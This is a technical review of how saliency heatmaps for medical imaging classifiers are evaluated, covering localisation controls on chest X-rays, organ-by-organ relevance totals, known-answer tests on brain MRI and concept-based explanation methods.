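Poor overlap between a heatmap and radiologists' marks can mean that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image or that the heatmap method is at fault. Saporta and colleagues point out that the classifier and the method can each be sound or faulty, and that three of the four combinations lead to poor overlap. The overlap score does not distinguish between these three, so a developer who blames the classifier may discard a good model.

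Even the fourth combination can score badly, as with a classifier that needs only one corner of an effusion.

### Moving the box

A high overlap can also be misleading, because many findings tend to occur in the same places. The average outline in Arun and colleagues' study scored well for this reason. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured the effect with a control borrowed from research on ordinary photographs. Qiu turned each heatmap into a box by keeping the pixels above half of the map's range, choosing the largest connected patch and drawing a rectangle around it. The control keeps the box's size but shifts it, places it at random or centres it in the image. If the moved box matches the radiologist's box as often as the original does, the position of the heat added no information. For each finding, Qiu compared the heatmap with whichever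 version of the control did best.

The main test used ChestX-ray14, the dataset CheXNet was trained on, which includes 984 boxes drawn by radiologists for eight findings. A predicted box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1, a lenient threshold. Each method was compared with controls that placed boxes without regard to the heatmap. Averaged over the findings, class activation mapping was correct 48% of the time and its best control 37%, about three quarters as often. Grad-CAM was correct 53% of the time and its best control 36%, about two thirds as often.

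Qiu set aside the enlarged heart because a box fixed in the middle of the image matches it for every patient on the more lenient of Qiu's two overlap measures. That measure requires only a tenth of the predicted box to lie inside the radiologist's. The heart is large and lies in almost the same place on every frontal X-ray, and the boxes from class activation mapping are also large. A perfect score for this finding therefore doesn't show that the heatmap responded to the patient's heart.

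On the remaining seven findings, the two methods reliably beat the moved box on only two to four, depending on the method and the overlap measure. Networks with two other architectures gave results in the same range. On CheXlocalize, both methods beat the moved box on two of eight findings by the lenient measure and on three by IoU. Grad-CAM's average there was slightly below its control's by the lenient measure (0.598 against 0.606).

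These counts are minimums, because some findings have only 79 boxes and choosing the strongest control on the same data makes the test strict. Even heatmaps that score poorly can contain some information about location. Grad-CAM was correct for only 13% of nodules, but whenever Grad-CAM and the control disagreed about a nodule, Grad-CAM's box was the correct one, which happened 7 to 10 times depending on the training run. Its heatmaps still contain far too little information about where nodules are for a doctor to depend on.

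Qiu also applied the test to the three benchmark radiologists in CheXlocalize, because if nobody could beat the moved box, the test would only show that the task is hard. It compared the radiologists' outlines with moved copies of those outlines. The originals did better than the copies on four to seven of the seven or eight findings counted. The test was slightly easier for the radiologists because it included only findings that both groups of radiologists had marked.

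The wide range for the radiologists comes partly from the size of their outlines. With the two senior radiologists as the reference, the benchmark group succeeded on seven of eight findings by IoU. When Qiu swapped the groups' roles, the senior radiologists succeeded on four. Both groups had the same instructions, but the benchmark group's outlines typically had 68% of the area of the senior radiologists' outlines. An outline of that size has an IoU of at most 0.68 with the larger one, even if it lies entirely inside it. A heatmap's score against a single group's outlines therefore depends on how that group tends to draw them.

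### Cut-offs and box sizes

Boxes from heatmaps vary in size far more than radiologists' outlines. On ChestX-ray14, the median box from class activation mapping had 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's box. Suppose such a box contains the radiologist's box completely. If the radiologist's box has an area of 1, the shared area is 1 and the combined area is 5.92, so

IoU = 1 / 5.92 ≈ 0.17

and no better placement can raise it. The box can't reach a pass mark of 0.25, however accurately it is centred. It passes the mark of 0.1 easily, because covering about 63% of the radiologist's box is enough.

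The size of the box depends on the cut-off, which researchers choose and, according to Qiu, rarely report. When Qiu raised it from 50% to 70% of the map's range, the median box shrank from 5.92 to 2.09 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of all 984 boxes that passed at 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share that passed at 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%, probably because the oversized boxes had fitted the largest findings well and the smaller boxes no longer did. The heatmaps were the same at both cut-offs, so a paper could report that its method had improved or worsened when only this setting had changed.

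### PACE

Qiu's study also introduces a method of its own, PACE, which multiplies two maps. One is the ordinary class activation map. The other measures how unusual each patch looks for its position. To compute it, Qiu used a network that had learned from X-rays without any disease labels and that converts each patch into a list of numbers. The score of the patch at position i in image x is

A(i) = minᵣ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(r)‖

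where f is the network's description of the patch and r runs over 1,000 other X-rays. A patch at the base of the left lung gets a high score if it differs from the base of the left lung in all 1,000. In the product, an area is hot only if it supports the diagnosis and also looks abnormal for its place.

With the usual settings, PACE was correct for 64% of the 984 boxes, compared with 53% for class activation mapping and 57% for Grad-CAM. PACE did better than its moved boxes on five or six of the seven findings. Its lead over class activation mapping shrank by about half when Qiu adjusted the cut-offs to make the boxes similar in size.

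The rest of the lead depends on how one draws the box. If several separate patches lie above the cut-off, one can draw it around the largest patch, around the patch with the hottest point, or around all of them together. The shares of correct boxes were:

| Method | Largest patch | Patch with the hottest point | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
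| PACE | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The rule hardly matters for the two older methods, because their maps usually form one blob. PACE's maps break into scattered pieces, and PACE does worse than both older methods under either alternative rule. Qiu also chose PACE's settings on the same 984 boxes, since ChestX-ray14 has no separate set for tuning. With those settings unchanged, PACE did better than Grad-CAM on CheXlocalize but worse than class activation mapping.

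PACE also describes the classifier less well. Qiu ran an occlusion test on a grid of 16 by 16 cells and checked whether the heatmap ranked the cells in the same order as the test did. On DenseNet-121 the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.22 for class activation mapping, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for PACE. PACE came last on the other two architectures as well. This is what one would expect, because half of the product comes from a network that has nothing to do with the classifier. Qiu suggests PACE for finding the affected region and class activation mapping for explaining the prediction, although a correlation of 0.22 is weak too. (For most of the vision-language models that Qiu cites for comparison, the correlation was below zero.)

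The anomaly map on its own gives the clearest reason not to treat overlap as evidence of faithfulness. It contains no information about the classifier or which disease the classifier is supposed to detect, yet it was correct 50% of the time, averaged over the eight findings, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM.

### Scans in three dimensions

On a CT or MRI scan, a heatmap has to highlight the right slice and the right place within it. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist judged this for breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI, rating 50 heatmaps of each kind from each classifier without knowing which classifier had produced them.

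One classifier was a 3D ResNet, a standard convolutional network, with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The radiologist judged that 37 of its 150 heatmaps highlighted a slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core. On the knee scans, where the network had to detect torn menisci, its AUROC was only 0.69, so inaccurate classification may partly explain the poor heatmaps. It does not explain them on the breast and lung scans, where the AUROC was 0.91 and 0.92.

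The other classifier was the team's Medical Slice Transformer. It encodes each slice separately and combines the slices using attention weights. Multiplying these by similar weights for the patches within a slice gives a heatmap of the whole scan. Of these maps, 136 highlighted the right slice and 57 pointed to the core of the lesion. The results differed greatly between body parts. On the knee scans, 47 of 50 maps highlighted the right slice, but only 3 pointed to the tear.

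The team changed the network and the heatmap method together, so the ratings do not show which change made the difference. A single radiologist gave the ratings as yes-or-no answers, with no outlines to check them against. Still, a score of 0 out of 150 is so low that another radiologist would be unlikely to give a very different one. Like the chest X-ray benchmarks, the ratings measure localisation, not faithfulness.

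### Misleading tests of faithfulness

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested the faithfulness of seven heatmap methods on a Medical Slice Transformer trained to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They ran the deletion test, in which a smaller area under the curve is better, with several ways of removing a patch.

The test was almost useless with black patches, because the methods that produce a separate map for each diagnosis scored about the same as removing patches in random order. Their areas were between 0.346 and 0.358, compared with 0.355 for random removal, where lower is better. The black value was far darker than anything in the test scans, so it probably disturbed the network wherever it appeared. The researchers then used attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's calculations without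 painting over it. The area for random removal rose to 0.512, while Grad-CAM scored 0.336. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, had scored slightly worse than random with black patches, but scored clearly better than random with attention masking, at 0.417.

The order of the two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, also changed with the type of removal. But they never differed by more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlapped, so this is little evidence of which is better. The gap between the heatmaps and random removal nearly disappeared, which is much stronger evidence that the test itself can fail.

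Comparisons between kinds of heatmap can also be unfair, because Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each diagnosis, whereas plain attention weights give one map for all of them. To correct for this, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from having a map for the diagnosis being tested.

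The classifier was only 57% accurate on 116 test scans, and the methods may rank differently with a better model. Looking at the maps would not have revealed the differences between methods. In the malignant example shown, every diagnosis-specific method highlighted the lesion, although their deletion areas were far apart. Attention masking works only for transformers. Anyone testing a convolutional network, like most of those in the chest X-ray studies, has to fill the removed area with something, and should report the result for random removal beside the heatmap result.

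## Can a heatmap be read organ by organ?

Organ outlines are easier to obtain than lesion outlines, which require a radiologist and a patient who has a lesion. Segmentation software can outline the lungs and heart on almost any chest X-ray, and brain atlases label the parts of a standard brain. With these outlines, a developer can add up a heatmap's relevance within each organ or brain region and give the doctor a list of named structures instead of a coloured overlay.

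### Adding up relevance

The developer starts with an anatomical mask for each structure, the set of pixels that belong to it. A segmentation model can draw the masks on the patient's own image, or software can align the scan with an atlas by warping one to fit the other, then copy the atlas's labels. The developer adds up the relevance inside each mask and converts the totals into relevance shares. The developer then ranks the structures by anatomical enrichment, which is a structure's relevance share divided by its share of the image area.

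On a chest X-ray, the result might look like this:

| Region | Share of image area | Relevance share | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Heart | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Rest of the image | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |

The lungs have the most relevance, but an even heatmap would give them 40% anyway because they are large. The heart ranks first by enrichment, with three times the relevance an even heatmap would give it. The last row also belongs in the list, because shortcuts such as laterality markers lie outside the organs.

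Chapagai and colleagues write enrichment as

E = (Σ_R L / Σ_Ω L) / (|R| / |Ω|)

where L is the relevance of a pixel, R the region and Ω the whole image. They correct for area because hospitals frame the chest differently. If the chest fills half of the X-ray at one hospital and 70% at another, an even heatmap has a relevance share of 0.5 at the first and 0.7 at the second, but an enrichment of 1 at both. When they treated the whole chest as one region, the Grad-CAM maps of a DenseNet-121 had a median enrichment of about 1.6. Those of a vision transformer were close to even, at 0.98 to 1.21. (Enrichment did little to show which of the networks' diagnoses were wrong.)

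The correction can favor small structures, because enrichment cannot exceed |Ω|/|R|, which is 2.5 for the lungs in the table and 10 for the heart. If the heart kept its 30% of the relevance and the lungs had the other 70%, the heart would still rank first, with an enrichment of 3.0 against 1.75, even though most of the relevance would be on the lungs. A very small structure can rank first because of a few high-relevance pixels, so it is safer to show the relevance share beside the enrichment.

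The developer must also decide what to do with negative relevance. If one half of an organ has a relevance of 3 and the other half −3, the sum is zero, and the organ disappears from the list even though both halves influenced the score. Counting only positive values, as Chapagai and colleagues did, leaves out the evidence against the diagnosis. Summing absolute values includes the evidence for and against the diagnosis but doesn't distinguish between them.

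Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, trained a network on brain MRI scans of 193 people with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy people, then totalled the LRP relevance in each region of a brain atlas. The raw totals mostly reflected region size, so the team divided each total by the number of voxels in the region and called the result relevance density. For any one heatmap, density ranks the regions in the same order as enrichment, because the two differ only by a constant factor.

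Their other correction, relevance gain, divides a region's relevance by that region's average relevance in healthy people, so regions with high relevance in everyone rank lower. The hippocampus, the amygdala and two nearby areas of the temporal lobe had the largest gains, which fits what doctors know about the disease. But the ranking by gain changed considerably with the LRP settings, probably because some settings leave healthy people with almost no relevance, and dividing by a number near zero inflates the result.

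The averages also hid large differences between patients. The network scored two patients above 90% for Alzheimer's disease, but the relevance was mainly in the temporal lobe for one and in frontal areas for the other. This could reflect subtypes of the disease, as Böhle and colleagues suggest, or errors in the heatmaps.

Researchers have since applied the same arithmetic elsewhere. Chang and colleagues add up the relevance in each layer of the retina, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks regions by their average relevance to study shortcuts.

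### Masks, borders and overlapping organs

Errors in the organ masks carry over into the organ-by-organ list. At one hospital, Chapagai and colleagues discarded masks with low estimated quality. At the others, they required a mask to include the heart and both lungs, with the lungs side by side and filling between 10% and 70% of the image. Nearly all masks passed. These checks catch gross failures, but a mask that passes can still cut off the corner of the chest where an effusion collects. The team therefore extended the chest region downwards at both sides and widened it all round. The enlarged region contained, on average, 96% to 99% of each area that radiologists had marked. However, it combines the lungs, the heart and the space between them, so a doctor cannot tell from its enrichment which organ the relevance is on.

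An atlas carries a different risk, because its regions may not match the patient's anatomy. Böhle and colleagues stress that their "hippocampus" is the area the atlas labels as hippocampus, not the patient's own. The alignment between scan and atlas is never perfect, and they expect it to be worse in brains that have lost tissue, which would make the list least reliable for the patients who have the disease.

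Relevance also spills across organ borders. If a Grad-CAM cell covers part of the heart's edge, with a quarter of its area on the heart and the rest on the lung, a sum over masks would credit about three quarters of the cell's relevance to the lung, even if the network responded only to the heart's edge. Widening the heart mask would recover some of that relevance, but even a small margin can enlarge a mask considerably. Extending the mask of a round structure 2 centimetres across by 2 millimetres in every direction increases its volume by 73%. The correction for size must then use the larger mask, and neighbouring masks begin to overlap.

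Overlapping organs also cause errors on X-rays. Pneumonia in the part of the left lung behind the heart occupies pixels that belong to both organs. If the software assigns those pixels to the heart alone, it will list the heart for a lung disease. Suppose 45% of the relevance lies on lung alone, 25% on heart alone and 15% where they overlap. The lungs' share is then 45% or 60%, and the heart's 25% or 40%, depending on which organ the overlap is assigned to. Counting it for both can push the total above 100%. The simplest solution is to list the overlap as a separate region. CT scans avoid the problem because they show the body in three dimensions.

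### From a heatmap to a written report

Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, turn the list of structures into text. Their network classifies tumours in brain MRI images as gliomas, meningiomas or pituitary tumours, and was right for 96% of the test images. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, then produces a heatmap, and software keeps the hottest pixels as an estimate of the tumour's outline. The software looks up these pixels in the Harvard-Oxford cortical atlas and calculates the percentage in each brain region. Finally, a language model uses the tumour type and the percentages to write a report in the style of a radiologist.

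The first problem is how the method chooses the hottest pixels. For each test image, the program tries cut-offs from the 70th to the 97th percentile and keeps the one that best matches the true tumour mask. A new patient has no such mask, and if one existed, the heatmap would not be needed to find the tumour. The choice matters because the best cut-off ranged from the 71st to the 96th percentile, which means keeping anything from the hottest 29% of the image to the hottest 4%. Nguezet and colleagues present the method as one that needs no extra segmentation data, but they also trained the network on tumour masks, through a second output that draws the tumour.

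Even with this help, the match was poor, with an average Dice score of 0.384. This score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. If the estimated outline and the tumour were the same size, 62% of the pixels the software looked up would lie outside the tumour.

In the atlas step, the program resizes a horizontal slice of the atlas to the dimensions of the image without aligning the two brains. The team had cropped the dark background from the MRI images, so a patient's brain may fill the full width of 225 pixels. If the atlas brain fills only the middle 80%, a point 20 pixels from the left edge of the patient's brain lands outside the atlas brain. The correct position would be about 18 pixels further in, a shift of more than a centimetre. Böhle and colleagues instead warped every scan to fit a reference brain before using their atlas. This would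 be difficult here, because a large tumour pushes the surrounding tissue out of place.

The choice of atlas causes further errors. The atlas labels the cerebral cortex, but 1,924 of the 4,834 images show tumours of the pituitary gland, which hangs beneath the brain. Another 1,707 show meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. The program also ignores pixels without a label and calculates the percentages from the rest. If 90 of 100 hot pixels have no label and 6 of the other 10 lie in the cingulate gyrus, the program lists the cingulate gyrus at 60%.

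The language model cannot detect any of this. In the published example, the report places 64.10% of the overlap in the front of the cingulate gyrus and includes a warning about impaired decision-making and a discussion of surgery. It also contains the claim that the diagnosis agrees with the "visual evidence", although the model's input template contains only text and numbers. The researchers scored the reports for vocabulary, readability and coherence, none of which measures correctness. They acknowledge that no radiologist has yet assessed clinical usefulness.

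### Tests with known answers

Even with perfect masks, the totals depend on the heatmap method. Chapagai and colleagues computed enrichment for their DenseNet with three methods. Grad-CAM and SHAP gave fairly similar results, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's results were much less similar to either, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.45.

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper conflict between methods. The researchers trained a network to estimate people's age from brain MRI and compared the heatmaps of 142 people with multiple sclerosis with those of similar people without it. LRP and Grad-CAM indicated that the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, contributed more to the estimate in people with the disease, while SmoothGrad indicated that they contributed less. The researchers consider these results mutually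 exclusive. Part of the conflict may arise because SmoothGrad, a gradient method, and LRP measure different things, but a doctor who received only one of these results would have no way of knowing this.

To find out which methods to trust, the team built prediction tasks with known answers from about 45,000 scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They calculated what each brain measurement should be, given the general pattern of the person's other brain measurements, and trained a network to predict only the difference between the actual and expected values. If a hippocampus measures 4.0 millilitres and the other measurements suggest 3.7, the target is 0.3. They used the difference because brain measurements rise and fall together. A network asked for the full volume of the hippocampus could estimate it from the size of the ventricles, and a heatmap that highlighted the ventricles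 would then be right. When the team removed the target region from the scans, prediction accuracy fell to almost nothing.

The team fitted the atlas masks to each person's brain and widened them by 2 millimetres to include the borders. They ranked the brain regions by relevance and counted a hit if the correct one was among the top three. They counted a false alarm if strong relevance appeared more than 2 centimetres from the correct region.

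| Target | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, SmoothGrad | False alarms, LRP | False alarms, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
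| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

The ranges for LRP cover four sets of rules for passing relevance back through the network. Grad-CAM's coarse grid does not fully explain its failures. Using a finer grid from an earlier layer raised its hit rate from 6% to 65% for the hippocampus but lowered it from 84% to 8% for the caudate.

Siegel and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned LRP and Grad-CAM to photographs, where objects are large and have sharp edges. Both located objects better than SmoothGrad did on a standard collection of photographs. The simplest form of LRP, which lacks the tuned rules, did well on the brain scans. SmoothGrad's success also depends on processing, since the researchers smoothed all the brain maps and kept only the top 1% of values.

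Some of the relevance that LRP placed far from the target region, counted as false alarms, could be correct. The networks predict the difference between a region's actual and expected size, and the expected size depends on the rest of the brain. A network may therefore need distant tissue to make the prediction, much as it needs a suppressor variable. Removing the target region would still ruin the prediction, so that check cannot rule this out. But SmoothGrad found little relevance far from the target in the same networks, and the need for distant tissue is a poor explanation for Grad-CAM's frequent failure to rank the correct region in the top three.

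These results cast doubt on older lists of brain regions, including the 2019 list by Böhle and colleagues. Their study used a rule that passes on only positive contributions. One of the four rule sets in the later test uses the same rule in all but the last layer, and it produced false alarms for the hippocampus in 72% of cases.

Böhle and colleagues had offered some evidence that their totals were meaningful. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there, with a correlation of −0.56 between volume and relevance. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020) also compares relevance with hippocampal volume, because there was no established measure of heatmap quality. A negative correlation would be expected if the network responded to shrinkage. However, Siegel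 and colleagues found that LRP tends to highlight sharp contrasts, such as the edges of the ventricles. As the hippocampus shrinks, fluid replaces it and creates more of these edges, so LRP itself could produce part of the correlation.

### The optic disc in glaucoma

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network should use to detect a real disease, but doctors often know which parts of an organ the disease damages first. Glaucoma enlarges the hollow in the middle of the optic disc and thins the rim around it. The rim usually thins first at the lower and upper parts of the temporal side (towards the temple) and last on the nasal side. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) checks whether heatmaps follow this pattern.

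They trained 20 networks with four architectures and divided the disc into six sectors, with everything outside it as a seventh. They began with nine heatmap methods but dropped two, because those maps changed too little when the team retrained the networks with half of the labels altered. For each remaining map, they kept the pixels above 75% of the maximum and recorded which sector contained the most of them. The results for images that the networks classified as glaucoma were:

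| Sector | Own test images | REFUGE | DRISHTI-GS1 | G1020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 23% | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| Lower temporal | 17% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| Upper temporal | 10% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Nasal | 16% | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| Lower nasal | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Upper nasal | 8% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Outside the disc | 17% | 24% | 15% | 28% |

On Sigut and colleagues' own images, the temporal and lower temporal sectors ranked highest, which partly matches the medical pattern. On the three outside collections, the nasal sector and the area outside the disc both ranked above the lower temporal sector. Sigut and colleagues conclude that heatmaps and medical criteria generally disagree. However, the networks were also less accurate on the outside collections. On G1020 their accuracy was close to chance, so there was little reason to expect those heatmaps to match the disease.

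The disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because the scores are not corrected for area. A common way of dividing the disc makes the temporal and nasal sectors twice as wide as the other four. If that applies here, halving the percentages for those two sectors gives a rough correction. It is rough because the percentages measure how often a sector ranked first. After this correction, the lower temporal sector ranks first or second within the disc in all four collections. The upper temporal sector, which doctors also expect to be damaged early, still ranks no higher than fourth in the three outside collections.

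The high scores outside the disc are harder to interpret. Sigut and colleagues suggest that the networks used nerve fibres near the disc or the texture of the retina. But Sourget and colleagues obtained near-chance results without the disc, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for their collection. A large background can also rank first simply because it contains more pixels.

### Hiding whole organs

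One can measure an organ's effect without a heatmap by hiding the whole organ and recording how the output changes. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.1 with both the lungs and the heart hidden, 0.5 with only the lungs visible, 0.2 with only the heart visible and 0.9 with both visible. Hiding the lungs from the full image lowers the probability by 0.7, and hiding the heart lowers it by 0.4. These drops add up to 1.1, more than the 0.8 drop from hiding both, because each organ raises the probability more when the other is visible.

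The Shapley values behind SHAP avoid this double counting by averaging each organ's contribution when it is added first and when it is added second. The lungs get 0.55, the average of 0.4 and 0.7, and the heart gets 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4. The two values add up to 0.8. Unlike relevance totals, these values come from the network's response to the organs and need no correction for area.

The results depend on how one hides an organ. If the software fills the heart's mask with black, the hole keeps the heart's shape and width. A network could detect an enlarged heart from the hole, and the results would then understate the heart's importance to the prediction.

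Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, apply the idea to CT scans. Their network outlines the lymph nodes and spleen for radiotherapy rather than making a diagnosis, and the method shows how much each nearby organ contributed to a part of the outline a user selects. Segmentation software identifies about nine organs, and the program hides an organ by giving it the density of air. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of combinations of hidden and visible organs.

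An explanation with 1,000 combinations took about an hour, or 3.6 seconds per combination, even though the program reused earlier results for about a third of the image patches. Nine organs have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so trying all of them would take about half an hour and give exact values. Trying every combination would be impossible with hundreds of smaller units.

The researchers also divided the scans into regular blocks that ignore anatomy. They tested each division by removing its units from most to least important, then in the opposite order. A wider gap between the two results means a better ranking. For the evidence that supported the outline, the blocks scored 0.83 and the whole organs 0.68, on a scale adjusted for comparison. However, some blocks contained the lymph nodes or spleen that the network should outline, so removing those blocks changes the result. Brioso and colleagues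 point out that this makes the comparison unfair and the blocks less informative for a doctor.

For false outlines, where the network marked tissue that it should not have, blocks cut along the organ borders scored best (0.67), followed by whole organs (0.53) and regular blocks (0.48). These differences are preliminary because the team tested only eight scans and did not ask clinicians to judge the results. The maps suggest a reason for the differences. Within a single organ, some parts contributed to the false outline and others counteracted it, and one value for the whole organ combines the two effects.

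## How can one tell what the model saw in the highlighted area?

Neither a heatmap nor a list of organs shows which property of a structure the classifier responded to. To find out, researchers can either search the network's internal values for traces of a property or edit the image until the prediction changes and examine what is different.

### Concept activation vectors

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat this list as a point in space and look for the direction in which a concept increases. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as an irregular margin. A developer runs tumour images with irregular margins and a set of random images through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. The concept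 activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the groups, pointing towards the images with the concept. The method does not change the network, and the network's training labels need not include the concept.

The developer then calculates how the class score changes when the activations move a little way along the vector:

S = ∇h · v

where h is the class score as a function of the layer's activations, ∇h is its gradient and v is the vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one patient's image is (2, −1), S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so more of the concept would raise the score. If the gradient for another patient is (0.5, −1), S is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and more of the concept would lower it. Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class by the share of its images with a positive S. A share of 0.9 means that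 the concept would raise the score in nine images out of ten, though perhaps only slightly, because the share ignores the size of S.

Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images for comparison each time. They keep a concept only if its share differs significantly from 0.5.

One test of the method used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high shares and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, the share was also high for a type of aneurysm that points to a more severe grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who advised the team said she would like the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

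In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions written into the image, then showed 50 people heatmaps from these networks. The participants judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The concept scores closely matched how well each network performed once the captions were removed. However, a concept score describes a whole class of images and has no location, so it cannot explain a particular hot area on a scan.

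### A separate heatmap for each channel

Concept Relevance Propagation, described in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), builds on the backward pass of LRP and preserves where in the image the relevance lies. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which produces one feature map. At a chosen layer, the developer sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero and then continues the backward pass. The resulting heatmap shows only the relevance that flowed through that channel.

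Suppose the class score is 6, the image is two by two pixels, and the layer has two channels. LRP assigns a relevance of 4 to channel A and 2 to channel B. The top-left pixel contributed 3 to channel A and the top-right pixel contributed 1, so channel A's relevance splits into 3 and 1. The top-right pixel contributed 3 to channel B and the bottom-left pixel contributed −1, so channel B's relevance splits into 3 and −1.

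| Heatmap | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel B only | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary LRP | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 6 |

A layer's channel maps add up to the ordinary map, because LRP divides each neuron's relevance separately and then adds the shares that arrive at each pixel. The top-right pixel is the hottest in the ordinary map, and the separate maps show that three quarters of its relevance came through channel B. A developer can also add up one channel's relevance inside an anatomical mask to get a list of organs for each channel.

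The channels have no names, so Achtibat and colleagues work out what a channel responds to by looking at the images in which it had the most relevance, cropped to the relevant parts. They choose images by relevance rather than activation because a channel can be highly active without contributing to the prediction. In a network for bird photographs, they named channels "red spot" and "black eyes" in this way, and they describe the names as their own subjective reading.

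The name given to a channel can be too narrow. In a network trained on everyday photographs, one channel helped to identify safes, whistles and can openers by the faint watermarks printed across those pictures. It also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Someone who had looked only at the safes would have called it a watermark channel. Several channels can also share one concept, and then no single channel's map shows all of it.

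Achtibat and colleagues compared their explanations with ordinary heatmaps in a test with 25 people per method. Participants had to judge whether a black border around a photograph had influenced the prediction. Those given the channel maps and example images recognised the border's influence in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% with Integrated Gradients, a gradient method. Participants did best with the channel maps but rated them the least clear of the explanations. They were not doctors, and unlike a radiologist inspecting a new classifier, they knew in advance which cue to look for.

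### Iron in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease

To make it easier to tell a changed signal from shrunken tissue, Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, used R2\* maps, in which every voxel holds a measured rate instead of a brightness. After the scanner sends a radio pulse into the tissue, the signal fades, and R2\* is the speed at which it fades:

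M(t) = M(0) · exp(−R2\* · t)

Here M(t) is the signal at time t. Iron makes the signal fade faster. In Alzheimer's disease, iron builds up in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the caudate nucleus, the putamen and the pallidum.

The team used 226 scans from 117 patients with probable Alzheimer's disease and 226 scans from 219 controls of similar age and sex. They trained a network to separate the two groups, with an extra training term that pushed the relevance inside the brain. They repeated the training 30 times with different data splits and starting weights. On average, the networks recognised 69.7% of the patients' scans and 81.6% of the controls', for a mean balanced accuracy of 75.6%.

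From the 30 runs, Tinauer and colleagues took the network with the best validation accuracy and computed a separate heatmap for each of the eight channels in its last convolutional layer. They then added up each map's relevance within the basal ganglia. In the four most important channels, the median totals on the left side were:

| Channel | Controls | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0129 | 0.0077 |
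| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0072 |
| 3 | 0.0062 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0068 |

Channel 2 had more relevance there in patients, while the other three channels had more in controls. All four differences are statistically significant. An ordinary heatmap adds the channels together, so opposite differences like these partly cancel out.

The measured R2\* values only partly fit this picture. In the basal ganglia, they were higher in patients than in controls on both sides (30.8 against 29.0 per second on the left, 30.6 against 29.2 on the right). Relevance in channel 1, however, differed only on the left, and on the right it was practically the same in patients (0.0271) and controls (0.0258). The mismatch is clearer in the left pallidum, where R2\* did not differ between the groups (36.4 in patients and 36.5 in controls) but relevance differed significantly in all four channels. Relevance may have spilled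 over from the neighbouring putamen, where R2\* was higher in patients, or the network may have responded to something other than the amount of iron, such as the shape of these structures.

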